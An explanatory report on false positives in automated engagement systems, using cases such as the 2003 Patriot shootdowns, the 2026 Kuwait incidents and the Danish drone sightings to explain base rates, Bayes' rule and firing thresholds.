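# Automated engagement on unverified detections: false positives, decoys and rules of engagement

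## What is an automated engagement system, and what is an unverified detection?

An automated engagement system combines sensors, software and a means of acting, so that machines do part or all of the work between noticing an object and acting against it. Examples include air-defence batteries, shipboard guns that fire on incoming missiles, counter-drone jammers, and software that blocks suspicious network traffic. Each starts from a detection, which is a sensor or software report that something of interest is present. The detection is unverified until other evidence establishes what caused it, which may be an enemy missile, a flock of birds, an electronic fault, an airliner or a friendly jet. Engagement means any action against the detected object, from firing at it to cutting off its network connection.

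Such a system can fail to act against a real threat or act against something that was never a threat. Both errors happened in Kuwait within a day of each other in March 2026, just after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

On the morning of 1 March, an Iranian drone hit a US command post at Port Shuaiba, a working seaport south of Kuwait City, and killed six soldiers. An Army review found that neither radar nor any other defensive measure had detected the drone and that no alarm sounded, the Associated Press reported in *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). Troops had sheltered in bunkers from 7 a.m. until a loudspeaker announced an "all clear" at about 9:38. They took off their helmets, and about 20 minutes later the drone came through the roof. It was a jet-powered Shahed attack drone that dived vertically onto the building, according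 to a Washington Post account that A News relayed in *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026).

About 21 hours after that strike, at around 7 a.m. on 2 March, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. U.S. Central Command, in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributed the losses to a mistake by Kuwaiti air defences. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* that people familiar with the episode suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. The mistake may therefore have involved a crewed fighter rather than a missile battery on the ground. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that a single F/A-18 may have launched three missiles while Iranian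 drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace.

If those accounts are right, a human pilot fired on the F-15Es, and the loss was not a failure of automation. Port Shuaiba was not one either, because no sensor gave any software data to act on. The two incidents illustrate two kinds of error that both people and machines make. They may also be linked. Air & Space Forces Magazine described Kuwaiti forces as on edge after the drone strike, and a link is plausible because a damaging miss gives everyone a reason to fire sooner next time, but no published finding establishes it.

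### From sensor to action

The path from sensor to action has seven steps: detect, track, classify, identify, decide, engage and assess. Some weapons do most of this alone. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that gives U.S. Navy ships a last layer of defence against missiles. The Navy describes it as the only deployed weapon of its class that performs its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. That list does not include identification as a separate function. *Last line of defense*, by the manufacturer RTX, describes control stations on the Block 1B version that let operators identify a target visually before engagement.

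A radar receiver always picks up some energy that no target reflected, so the software reports a detection only when the signal exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches fainter targets but lets more noise through. The threshold may not explain why the drone at Port Shuaiba was missed. If no usable signal from the drone reached a sensor, no threshold setting would have helped, and the explanation lies in the type and position of the sensors and how the drone approached. The Army concluded that it had made every effort to protect the soldiers, but survivors said in sworn statements that they had asked for a counter-drone system before the strike and not received one, as ABC News reported in *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'* (2026). The nearest Patriot, a US surface-to-air missile system, was more than ten miles away and poorly suited to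 shooting down drones.

Tracking joins successive detections into a path with a speed and a heading. When two objects fly close together, the software can swap their detections and assign an attacker the track and label of a friendly aircraft. It can also split one object into two tracks, or drop a track when a few scans in a row miss the object.

Classification sorts a track by kind, such as aircraft, ballistic missile, drone or bird. This step failed at Tower 22, a small US outpost in Jordan, in January 2024. The Washington Post (2025) reconstructed the attack from the Army's investigation. At about 5:31 a.m. a screen in the operations centre showed an unknown object approaching from the south while the watch team was following a friendly drone coming in to land. Nobody assessed the object as a threat or ordered the base to take cover, and four minutes later an attack drone killed three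 soldiers. The crew told investigators that they had not seen the drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or judged too far away to matter. The radars could not classify an object as a drone, so an exhausted night crew had to do it. For the soldiers asleep in their quarters, the result was much the same as at Port Shuaiba, but the remedy is different because the system at Tower 22 had detected an object and nobody acted on it.

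A classifier can also mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. In March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew fired, believing they were defending themselves, and killed both airmen, as Brookings recounts in *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

Identification establishes who the object belongs to. Military aircraft carry IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no answer is only weak evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't answer either. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a missing reply alone does not justify an attack, and that the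 pilot should then identify the aircraft by sight. It was unclear whether the three F-15Es had their IFF switched on. In the Tornado case, either the jet's transponder failed or the battery could not receive its signal.

At the decision step, a person or a program applies rules of engagement, the orders governing when, where and at what targets forces may fire, to the output of the earlier steps. A sound rule leads to the wrong decision if the identification is wrong, and it can also do so if the person or program lacks information that someone else holds. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States. Brookings cites the British finding that its crew therefore lacked the widest available picture of the airspace.

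The engagement itself can miss its target or hit something else. A heat-seeking missile follows whatever heat source its seeker has locked onto, and a jammer can disrupt any receiver in range that uses the same frequency, including bystanders' receivers.

Assessment then establishes what the engagement achieved. Operators who mistake a miss for a kill leave a threat in the air, while those who fail to recognise a kill fire another missile at wreckage. They may also be wrong about what they hit. On the morning of the F-15E losses, Kuwait's defence ministry announced that it had confronted "a number of hostile aerial targets". It said only in a later statement that several US aircraft had crashed.

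### The four outcomes

At any of these steps there are two possible reports and two possible states of the world, which gives four outcomes.

| | A valid target is present | No valid target is present |
|---|---|---|
| **The system reports a target** | True positive (TP) | False positive, or false alarm (FP) |
| **The system reports no target** | False negative, or miss (FN) | True negative (TN) |

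Port Shuaiba belongs in the lower left cell. The F-15Es belong in the upper right if the pilot who apparently took them for hostile aircraft counts as part of the system.

Three measures follow from counting the cases in each cell:

- Detection rate = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real targets that the system reports.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of non-targets that the system reports as targets.
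- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of reported targets that are real.

People often confuse the false-positive rate with one minus the precision. The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that trigger an alarm, while one minus the precision is the share of alarms that are false. If a manufacturer advertises a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, 1 in 100 non-targets should trigger an alarm. A crew judging whether an alarm is real needs the precision, which also depends on the base rate, the share of all observed objects that are real targets.

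Error rates need care even before the base rate is considered. True negatives are hard to count because an empty sky has no definite number of non-targets, so radar engineers often state false alarms per hour or per scan instead. The meaning of "target" also changes from one step to the next. A radar that reports a friendly F-15E has produced a true positive if its task is to find aircraft. The report becomes a false positive only when somebody labels the aircraft hostile. The drone that struck Tower 22 was a true positive at detection and a false negative at classification. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the step it applies to and the definition of a target.

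A wrongful engagement is an engagement of something that was not a valid target. Most false positives harm nobody, because a later step filters them out. A wrongful engagement can also happen without a false positive, such as when every report up to launch is correct but the missile locks onto the wrong aircraft.

### What a false detection can be

Some false detections do not come from a real object. Random noise in a receiver occasionally crosses the detection threshold, but it rarely does so twice in the same place, so a second scan usually removes it. A faulty sensor is harder to catch, because a failed component or a software error can generate the same false report on every scan, and the repetition looks like confirmation. An operator needs a different sensor to expose the fault, preferably one that shares no parts or software with the first. Clutter consists of real echoes from things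 the operator is not looking for, such as hills, waves, rain or birds, and its motion often distinguishes it from a target.

In other false detections, the object is real but somebody has misidentified it, and it may be friendly. In February 2026 the US military used a laser to shoot down a US Customs and Border Protection drone, according to members of Congress in Michigan Public's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026). On 4 December 2026 an F-16 pilot ejected over the Strait of Hormuz. In a preliminary assessment, Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", as Slayton reported in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (2026), though it was unclear whether anything had struck the jet.

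The object may also be civilian or harmless. Earlier in February the border agency had itself fired a counter-drone laser at what it believed was a Mexican cartel's drone. The transportation secretary announced that the threat had been neutralised, but Michigan Public (2026) reported that a US official later said the object appeared to have been a mylar party balloon.

A decoy is an object or signal that an adversary makes so that the defender will mistake it for a target. Its maker studies the defender's tests so that the decoy will pass them, whereas friends and civilians generally want to be identified correctly and can help by answering a query or filing a flight plan.

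The difference between an empty detection and a misidentified object matters because the same check has opposite effects on them. Suppose a radar reports a track and the operator asks a second radar to confirm it. If noise caused the report, the second radar will probably show nothing. If the track is a friendly jet, the second radar will show it too, and the operator will be more confident that something is there but know no more about whose it is. Correcting a misidentification requires a different kind of evidence, such as an IFF reply, a flight plan or a look at the aircraft. Firing at noise wastes a missile and may cause falling debris, but firing at a misidentified aircraft may kill its crew.

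### Where the person stands

Writers on automated weapons distinguish three arrangements by the role a person plays in each engagement. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before the system acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene.

The Patriot can work in either of the first two ways. Under the US Army manual that Brookings cites, crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which the software detects and tracks and a person decides whether to fire. Against ballistic missiles, crews may use either mode but typically use the automatic one, in which the system proceeds unless the operator overrides it, because a human decision adds delay and there is little time to respond. So the form of human control may be a setting that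 the crew changes with the expected threat rather than a fixed property of the machine.

A landmine has no human in the loop. Enough pressure on the plate serves as detection, classification and decision at once, and there is no identification step.

Official definitions set a different boundary. The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so a Patriot in automatic mode and a landmine both count as autonomous. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and consider it too broad to be very useful in debate, since it includes systems that have existed for decades. They make a similar complaint about the definition of lethal autonomous weapons that a United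 Nations expert group agreed on in 2026. That definition covers systems capable of engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life, which includes even weapons that shoot only at missiles, because the debris can kill people if it lands on a town.

### The same chain in a computer network

Neither definition covers software that defends a network, because such software is not a weapon, but it follows the same steps. An intrusion prevention system inspects traffic (detect) and groups the packets that belong to one connection (track). It compares the packets with patterns of known attacks or a model of normal traffic (classify) and links them to a source address (identify). If the result passes a threshold, a rule selects a response (decide), the firewall blocks the address (engage), and the system checks whether the traffic has stopped (assess). An administrator may approve each block,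 monitor the blocks and reverse any of them, or see them only afterward in a log.

The four outcomes also apply here. A missed intrusion is a false negative, and a block on a paying customer is a wrongful engagement. Identification is again a weak point. Hundreds of people may share one internet address, so a block aimed at one attacker can cut off all the others. In some attacks, the sender can also forge the source address so that the defender blocks an innocent party. The engagement itself differs most, because an administrator who notices a mistaken block can lift it within minutes.

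## How many detections are real?

A sensor's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, depends on the base rate of targets around it as well as on its own error rates. A system whose alarms are nearly always real during a missile barrage can, with the same hardware and software, produce mostly false alarms in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose that N objects pass through the area a sensor watches and that a share b of them are real targets. The sensor reports a share d of the targets (its detection rate) and a share f of everything else (its false-positive rate). It then produces N × b × d true alarms and N × (1 − b) × f false ones. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives the precision, and N cancels out:

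Precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

This is a form of Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. Before the alarm, the chance that a given object is a target is b. After the alarm, it is the precision. The rule is easier to apply in terms of odds:

Odds that the alarm is real = b/(1 − b) × d/f

The first factor is the odds, before the alarm, that the object is a target, and an alarm multiplies those odds by the ratio d/f. If a sensor catches every target and mislabels 1 non-target in 1,000, that ratio is 1,000. A crew that started with even odds can then be almost certain the target is real, but if the odds were 1 to 4,500, the alarm is still more likely to be false than true. Network defenders have the same problem, because attacks make up a tiny share of the traffic they inspect.

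### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews faced roughly one threatening ballistic missile for every 4,500 coalition sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). According to a review of the system's performance by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days. In the same period, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending.

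If each sortie counts as one non-target and the system catches every missile, precision depends only on how often the system mislabels a sortie as a missile.

| Sorties mislabelled | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 96% |

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 sorties, more than four in five alarms would have been false. At about 1 in 4,600, there would have been as many true alarms as false ones. For 99 per cent of alarms to be real, the system could have mislabelled no more than about 1 sortie in 450,000, and the coalition flew only about one-eleventh of that number.

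The detection rate hardly affects this result. If the system had caught only eight of the nine missiles while still mislabelling 1 sortie in 1,000, its precision would have fallen from 18 to 16 per cent. Catching all nine and mislabelling only 1 in 10,000 would raise it to 69 per cent. When targets are rare, nearly all the gain in precision comes from mislabelling fewer non-targets, and a test that fires only at real targets does not measure how often the system mislabels non-targets.

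### What to count

The outcome in Iraq was less bad than those in the middle rows of the table, but still serious. The Patriot system classified two coalition aircraft, one of them the British Tornado, as attacking missiles, and Patriot batteries shot them down, killing three crew members.

Two aircraft in 41,000 sorties is about 1 in 20,000. But the batteries carried out only 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so nearly one engagement in five was wrongful. An air commander can use the first figure to estimate the risk to each flight, but it would badly mislead a battery crew with an alarm on the screen, who need the second.

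A third way of counting, by possible observations of friendly aircraft, gives an even lower error rate. The Defense Science Board noted that the coalition had about 60 Patriot fire units in the field, so the possible observations ran into the millions. If every unit had seen every sortie once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, and two shootdowns would be less than one in a million. The 2.5 million figure is an upper limit on single sightings, since many flights never came near most of the batteries. But a radar updates each track many times, and the software can change the track's label at each update.

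Suppose a buyer demands software that mislabels no more than one friendly aircraft in a million observations. With 2.5 million observations in a month of war, the buyer should still expect two or three false alarms. To reduce that to one false alarm in ten such wars, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 25 million, and it would be difficult to show by testing that a system meets that figure. The Board concluded more generally that with so many observations, even very improbable failures could lead to friendly-fire losses.

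The two shootdowns also set only a lower limit on how often the software was wrong. They exclude cases where a crew fired and missed, or recognised the false label and held fire. If shootdowns occur independently, two events are consistent with an underlying shootdown rate anywhere from about 1 in 6,000 sorties to 1 in 170,000.

### Denmark, September and October 2025

Investigators in Iraq could establish afterwards what each missile had been fired at, but nobody established what most of the detections in Denmark in the autumn of 2025 were, so no one can calculate what share of the Danish detections were real.

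Copenhagen Airport suspended flights on the evening of 22 September after people saw objects in its airspace. Reports from other airports and from military bases followed within days, shortly before Denmark was due to host a European Union summit. Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen called the events the most serious hybrid attacks on Danish infrastructure to date. A hybrid attack is a hostile act short of open war whose perpetrator stays hidden.

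*Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026), by the Danish defence command (Forsvarskommandoen), summarises the armed forces' review of their own response to aerial sightings. Between 22 September and 6 October, military units filed nearly 200 special reports of objects in the air. The reports varied in quality. The command considered it very likely that some of the objects were not drones, and one could have been a glider.

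The command identified two failings that affect how Bayes' rule can be applied. Before and during the episode, it had no clear picture of the normal level of drone activity over its own installations, so it had no base rate and could not say how far the situation differed from an ordinary fortnight. It also had no rigorous way of judging how likely it was that a given report concerned a drone. For the first week, until 29 September, every such report went out under the heading "drone incident", whether or not anyone had validated it, so anyone counting reports by heading would have counted every detection as a drone. The command then changed the heading to "report of air observation" and began to apply a validation method the next day.

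#### The shots at Borris

The most serious case happened on 28 September at Borris, a training area in western Jutland where a unit was guarding Ukrainian trainees. The duty officer ordered soldiers to shoot, and they fired 43 rifle rounds at what they took to be a drone.

According to the account Forsvarskommandoen gave in June 2026, an employee noticed a flying object at about 20:05, and a check on a flight-tracking service indicated a commercial aircraft at 2,800 metres. Ten minutes later, people in several parts of the camp saw an object at 150 to 200 metres, large enough to fill most or all of a rifle sight. The soldiers fired at about 20:20. Air-traffic data showed no relevant flights over Borris at that time, and the command judged it unlikely that they had fired at a crewed aircraft by mistake.

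That judgement relied on an incorrect time for the shots. After journalists found witnesses who had heard the shots earlier, the army revised the time of the firing to between 20:06 and 20:08, when a Norwegian airliner was passing over. It used a soldier's video from 20:06 and a telephone call at 20:07:57, which it believes someone made after the shooting. According to B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender forkert tidslinje i sag om skud ved passagerfly* (2026), the army command had already arrived at those times before an earlier account in November 2025, which nevertheless gave 20:20. The revised account does not explain the change. The armed forces now accept that they cannot rule out that the shots were fired while a civil aircraft was passing, according to Swissinfo's *Las Fuerzas Armadas danesas admiten fallos en un informe*.

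The army still maintains that nobody shot at the airliner. It says the aircraft was flying at 2,100 metres and never came closer than about 2,700 metres to the soldiers, whose ammunition could reach a height of at most 1,900 metres. This is good evidence that the soldiers could not have hit the airliner, but it doesn't show whether they were aiming at it. For its claim that they were not, the army relies on the soldiers, who are certain that they fired at drones and in a different direction.

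The evidence on whether the target was an airliner is mixed. Documents seen by the Danish broadcaster DR described the supposed drone as a fixed-wing, propeller-driven craft with white, green and red lights. According to MTV Uutiset, citing DR, the airliner was a propeller aircraft with lights that fit this description. But a regional airliner some 28 metres across spans only about 0.6 degrees at 2,700 metres, little more than the full moon and too little to fill an ordinary rifle sight. If the witnesses described the size correctly, they saw something else. However, the size and distance of a lit object are hard to judge at night, and the defence command said its forces lacked equipment for measuring distance. The June finding of "unlikely" has lost its main support, and nothing published since has established what the target was.

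#### What the police found

Danish police received more than 7,000 reports nationwide and confirmed none of them, but acknowledged that they had lacked the right equipment, according to EFE's *La Policía no halla pruebas de que drones provocaran cierre del aeropuerto* (2026). One district, covering central and western Jutland, took more than 900 reports in nine days. Its chief inspector said in B.T.'s *Midt- og Vestjyllands Politi har ikke fundet beviser for droner* (2026) that in a large share of those cases officers could see at once that the object was very probably a helicopter, an aeroplane or a satellite. Police investigated some of the others more deeply, but could neither support the witnesses' accounts nor rule out illegal drones.

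The police reached the same position on Copenhagen Airport after nine months. Reuters' *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (2026) reported that they could neither confirm nor rule out that there had been drones, and that they closed the case without a suspect. The lead investigator said in Omni's *Danska drönarlarm varken bekräftade eller avfärdade* (2026) that some witness statements and isolated radar echoes remain unexplained. At the time of the incident, the police had said that a capable actor was probably behind the flights. The investigator conceded in June that they had not made their reservations clear enough.

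#### What the military still believes

The armed forces have not withdrawn their own conclusion, which covers only military sites, since the police are responsible for assessing the airport sightings. Forsvarskommandoen holds that "several" of the sightings at its installations were drones, based on soldiers' observations and technical information, but its summary does not include a number or a list. The army also says the targets at Borris were probably drones.

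The summary does describe three other incidents. On 25 September the crew of a military vessel reported seeing several drones, both by eye and with thermal imaging, four of which surrounded the vessel. On 26 September observers at an air base used thermal equipment to confirm drones and tried to jam them, with no visible effect. The same day, a base reported drones over a period of about six hours, during which the defenders used jamming and, once, a shotgun. Nobody found a crashed drone afterwards.

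Thermal imaging is good evidence that an object was there, because it rules out a reflection in a camera lens. It is weaker evidence of what the object was, because aircraft are also warm. The failed jamming is ambiguous because jammers don't affect drones that fly without a radio link or objects that aren't drones. The absence of wreckage is slight evidence against a drone in the shotgun incident and almost none in the others.

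In November 2026 Denmark's defence minister, Jeppe Bruus, told a parliamentary committee that there would be unequivocal proof of hostile drones only if Denmark had brought one down and examined it, or if another country had admitted to flying it. Bruus said in B.T.'s *Forsvarsminister forsvarer manglende entydigt bevis i dronesagen* (2026) that the lack of such proof was unsurprising, because hybrid warfare is meant to be hard to attribute. His argument is fair on who sent the drones but less convincing on whether there were any, since a clear photograph or a good radar track could show that without a wreck or a confession. It also makes the claim very hard to disprove, because he would expect proof to be missing whether or not there were drones.

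### How a search produces sightings

The number of military reports in Denmark rose while the armed forces were deploying extra soldiers and sensors to look for drones. Better surveillance may have caught drones that earlier patrols would have missed, but reports would have risen even if there had been no drones.

Suppose the sentries at a base see 1,000 ordinary objects in a night, such as aircraft, satellites and birds, and mistake 1 per cent of them for drones. They file 10 reports. If the base then trebles the number of sentries, the same objects get 3,000 looks and the reports rise to 30. If being on alert also makes each sentry twice as likely to mistake an object for a drone, the reports rise to 60. A commander looking at a graph of the reports would see what appeared to be a growing attack, even though no drones were ever present.

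The same thing happens with a whole population. According to Fortune (2025), Danish authorities asked the public to report all suspicious activity while hundreds of earlier sightings were still unconfirmed. People who rarely look at the night sky began to study it, and many did not know what a drone looks like in the dark. The airport employee who raised the first alarm in Copenhagen told investigators that she had never seen a drone in real life. According to sUAS News' *The Drone That Wasn't* (2026), a trade-press account based on reporting by the Danish outlet Frihedsbrevet, police experts who examined her colleague's video of the objects concluded that the large light was a training aircraft with permission to be there and that the small, darting one was lens flare.

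The response to a sighting can also cause false reports. After the first alarm, the authorities sent up a police helicopter to look for the intruders. Another airport worker saw the helicopter and reported it as a drone, sUAS News found.

A commander who combines reports needs to know whether they are independent. If one report multiplies the odds of a drone by ten, a second report of equal quality raises them to a hundred times the original odds, but only if the two are independent. The report of the helicopter confirmed nothing, because the first report had caused it. Reports from two sentries who watch the same airliner after hearing the same radio warning are not independent either, and a hundred such reports may carry little more weight than one.

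A rise in sightings can nonetheless be genuine. Air traffic controllers counted 166 drone sightings at Germany's 15 international airports in the first half of 2026, up from 101 a year earlier. Fakti's *Number of drone sightings at German airports has risen significantly* (2026) reported that Berlin had 28, against eight in the whole of 2025, and that the controllers thought a new detection system explained the increase. If that system is as reliable as they believe, many of the extra sightings are drones that nobody would have noticed before. The same week, security officials found a drone loaded with explosives near a Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig airport. A count of reports cannot show whether a rise comes from more drones, better detection or more mistakes. Investigators have to follow up individual reports to find out what the objects were.

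### El Paso, February 2026

US agencies fired a counter-drone laser on the Texas-Mexico border twice in about two weeks. Officials have given conflicting accounts of both firings.

The first became public because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil aviation regulator, closed the airspace over El Paso late on 10 February. It announced a ten-day closure but lifted it after about eight hours. The transportation secretary blamed an incursion by a cartel drone. The US official who said the object was apparently a party balloon also said Customs and Border Protection had shot it down with the Pentagon's permission. Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, said the cartel explanation was not what Congress had been told, according to NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026).

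Later reports disagree even on whether the laser hit anything. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026), it did not. CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas* says the system "targeted" a balloon, which could mean a hit or a miss. The reason for the closure is also disputed. Muntean, Skores and Dautrich (2026), in *Pentagon shoots down US Customs and Border Protection drone with laser system*, attribute it to the laser rather than to any drone. They report that the Defense Department wanted to use the weapon before the two agencies had met to review its effects on aviation, so the FAA closed the airspace. The closure forced medical evacuation flights to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away.

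In the second case, late in February, the military brought down the border agency's own drone near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles from El Paso. The agencies acknowledged in a joint statement that a "seemingly threatening" aircraft had been engaged in military airspace, but members of Congress were the ones who identified it as the border agency's. Reports differ on whether the military fired on Wednesday or Thursday. CBS News reported that the border agency had not told the Pentagon that its drone would be in the area.

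A better camera or radar might have distinguished a balloon from a drone. A telephone call could have saved the border agency's aircraft, but better sensors would not have, because that aircraft really was a drone.

The two firings also show why "the base rate of drones" is too imprecise to act on. Officials told Congress that they had detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern border in the last six months of 2024, the Associated Press reported. That is nearly 150 a day, which makes it quite likely that an unknown small object there is a drone, but not that the drone is hostile. To judge that, a crew would need to know what share of the drones in that particular airspace belong to cartels, and the border agency's own flights lower that share. The 27,000 figure is also a count of detections, so it includes any balloons and birds that the sensors mistook for drones.

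There are real targets on the border. In September 2026 military officials said that a laser had brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks and that drone activity had fallen by 75 per cent, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*. That count alone doesn't show that all 11 engagements were correct, because a tally of drones brought down would also have included the border agency's aircraft as a success.

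### Why a base rate fails elsewhere

A hypothetical counter-drone sensor flags 95 per cent of attack drones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other objects. The table gives its precision, the share of its detections that are attack drones, at three locations.

| Setting | Attack drones among objects seen | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Under heavy attack | 1 in 5 | 96% |
| Under occasional attack | 1 in 100 | 49% |
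| At peace | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the sensor as 96 per cent reliable in combat, but at a peacetime airport more than 99 in 100 of its alarms would be false.

The Defense Science Board saw such a mismatch in Iraq. Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, was designed for heavy missile attacks, but the crews faced nine missiles in a month, among tens of thousands of friendly flights. Forsvarskommandoen was also cautious about applying lessons from Ukraine, where hundreds of explosive drones arrive every day. It thought only some of them would transfer to Denmark, chiefly the value of a dense network of sensors and a range of weapons.

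Estonia lies somewhere between the two. Between March and November 2026, 39 Ukrainian drones entered its airspace, on 12 separate days, and six came down on its territory, according to ERR's *Ukraina droonid on sisenenud Eesti õhuruumi kokku 39 drooniga*. The defence minister, Martin Herem, believes they strayed there during attacks by thousands of drones on nearby parts of Russia. Estonians have wreckage to examine, which the Danes never had, so an unexplained object over eastern Estonia on the night of such an attack is far more likely to be a drone than a similar light over Jutland, though on most other nights it is not. A base rate averaged over the year would therefore be too low for the nights of the attacks and too high for the rest. Even with good knowledge of the threat, the air force issued some warnings for drones that never arrived, and it learned of one drone only when someone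 found the remains. None of the 39 was an attack on Estonia, so a system that fired on all of them as hostile would have had a precision of zero.

The base rate can also differ between kinds of object in the same sky at the same time. When the three F-15Es went down over Kuwait, Iranian drones were reportedly crossing the border, and a large share of unknown tracks may well have been hostile. The hostile share of tracks that flew like fighters was probably much lower. A pilot or program that applies the drones' base rate to a jet starts from the wrong odds, and an accurate sensor reading may not be enough to correct them.

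The false-positive rate also changes from place to place, although calculations using Bayes' rule treat it as a property of the sensor. It is an average over the non-targets present during the measurement. A sensor tuned to ignore gulls on a test range may never have been exposed to a party balloon, a glider or a police helicopter. An operator who moves it to a new site has to measure the rate again. The best time is a quiet period, when intruders are rare, because nearly every alarm is then false and the count gives the false-alarm rate almost directly. Denmark had no record of alarms from such a period in September 2025. It is now installing acoustic sensors, radio-frequency sensors and cameras that feed a single picture of drone activity, and these could provide that record.

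## How sure should a system be before it acts?

A crew that knows how likely an alarm is to be real must still decide whether that probability justifies firing. That depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. A 10 per cent chance that an object is an attack drone may be reason enough to fire if the only alternative is a party balloon, but not if it could be an airliner.

### The expected-cost rule

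Let p be the probability that the object is a real target. Let C_FP be the cost of a wrongful engagement and C_FN the cost of wrongly holding fire, each measured against what would have happened if the crew had chosen correctly. The expected cost of an option is the cost of getting it wrong multiplied by the chance of getting it wrong:

- Firing: (1 − p) × C_FP
- Holding fire: p × C_FN

Firing has the lower expected cost when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

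p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a wrongful engagement is nine times as bad as wrongly holding fire, the crew should fire only when it is more than 90 per cent sure of its target. If wrongly holding fire is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to assign a value to either error separately. But a crew that follows the rule with a 10 per cent threshold will be wrong almost nine times in ten when it fires at objects that barely pass.

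A less reliable weapon also raises the threshold, because holding fire does less harm if the shot would probably have missed. If the two errors would otherwise be equally bad, an interceptor that works half the time halves C_FN and raises the threshold from 50 to 67 per cent.

### How strong the evidence must be

A crew rarely knows p directly. It has a base rate, b, and some evidence, such as an object's speed or its failure to answer a radio query. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the object is a target, divided by the probability of seeing it if the object is not. For a simple alarm, this is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. Combining the cost rule with the odds form of Bayes' rule gives:

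Fire when the likelihood ratio > (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − b) / b

The Defense Science Board's figures for Iraq give more than 4,000 friends for each enemy. If shooting down a friend is as bad as letting an enemy through, the evidence must therefore favour "enemy" by more than 4,000 to 1 before the system fires. The required ratio rises to 36,000 to 1 if shooting down a friend is nine times as bad, and is still 444 to 1 if letting an enemy through is nine times as bad.

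Few single pieces of evidence are that strong. If 1 friendly aircraft in 20 fails to answer an IFF query and no enemy ever answers correctly, a missing reply has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favor of the aircraft being an enemy. If the odds were 4,000 to 1 that the aircraft was a friend, they are still 200 to 1 after the missing reply.

### Moving the threshold

Most sensors produce a score, and someone has to choose the score at which the system reports a target. Weiner and Rocklin, in *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense*, model the scores of warheads and harmless objects as two overlapping bell curves. If the peaks are two standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures a curve's spread), a threshold halfway between them misses 16 per cent of the warheads and passes 16 per cent of the harmless objects as warheads. Lowering the threshold to the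 peak of the harmless objects cuts the misses to about 2 per cent but passes half of the harmless objects. A sensor that separated the peaks by four standard deviations could hold both errors to about 2 per cent.

A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from very strict to very lax, so it shows every available compromise between the two. Choosing a threshold means choosing a point on the curve, and changing the curve itself requires better sensing. The slope at each point is the likelihood ratio of a score exactly at that threshold, so the best point is where the slope equals the likelihood ratio that the cost rule requires.

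Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, use a simple formula for such a curve. If d is the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then:

f = d / (c − (c − 1)d)

The number c measures the sensor's quality. At c = 1 the sensor does no better than chance, and higher values are better. The table applies the formula to two sensors, assuming half of all objects are targets and using the best threshold for each cost ratio.

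| Wrongful engagement : wrongly holding fire | Sensor with c = 100 | Sensor with c = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 : 1 | Reports 71% of targets, 2.4% of non-targets | Reports 91% of targets, 1.0% of non-targets |
| 1 : 1 | Reports 91% of targets, 9.1% of non-targets | Reports 97% of targets, 3.1% of non-targets |
| 1 : 9 | Reports 98% of targets, 29% of non-targets | Reports 99% of targets, 9.4% of non-targets |

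Going down a column, the system catches more targets and wrongly reports more non-targets. Going across a row, both errors fall.

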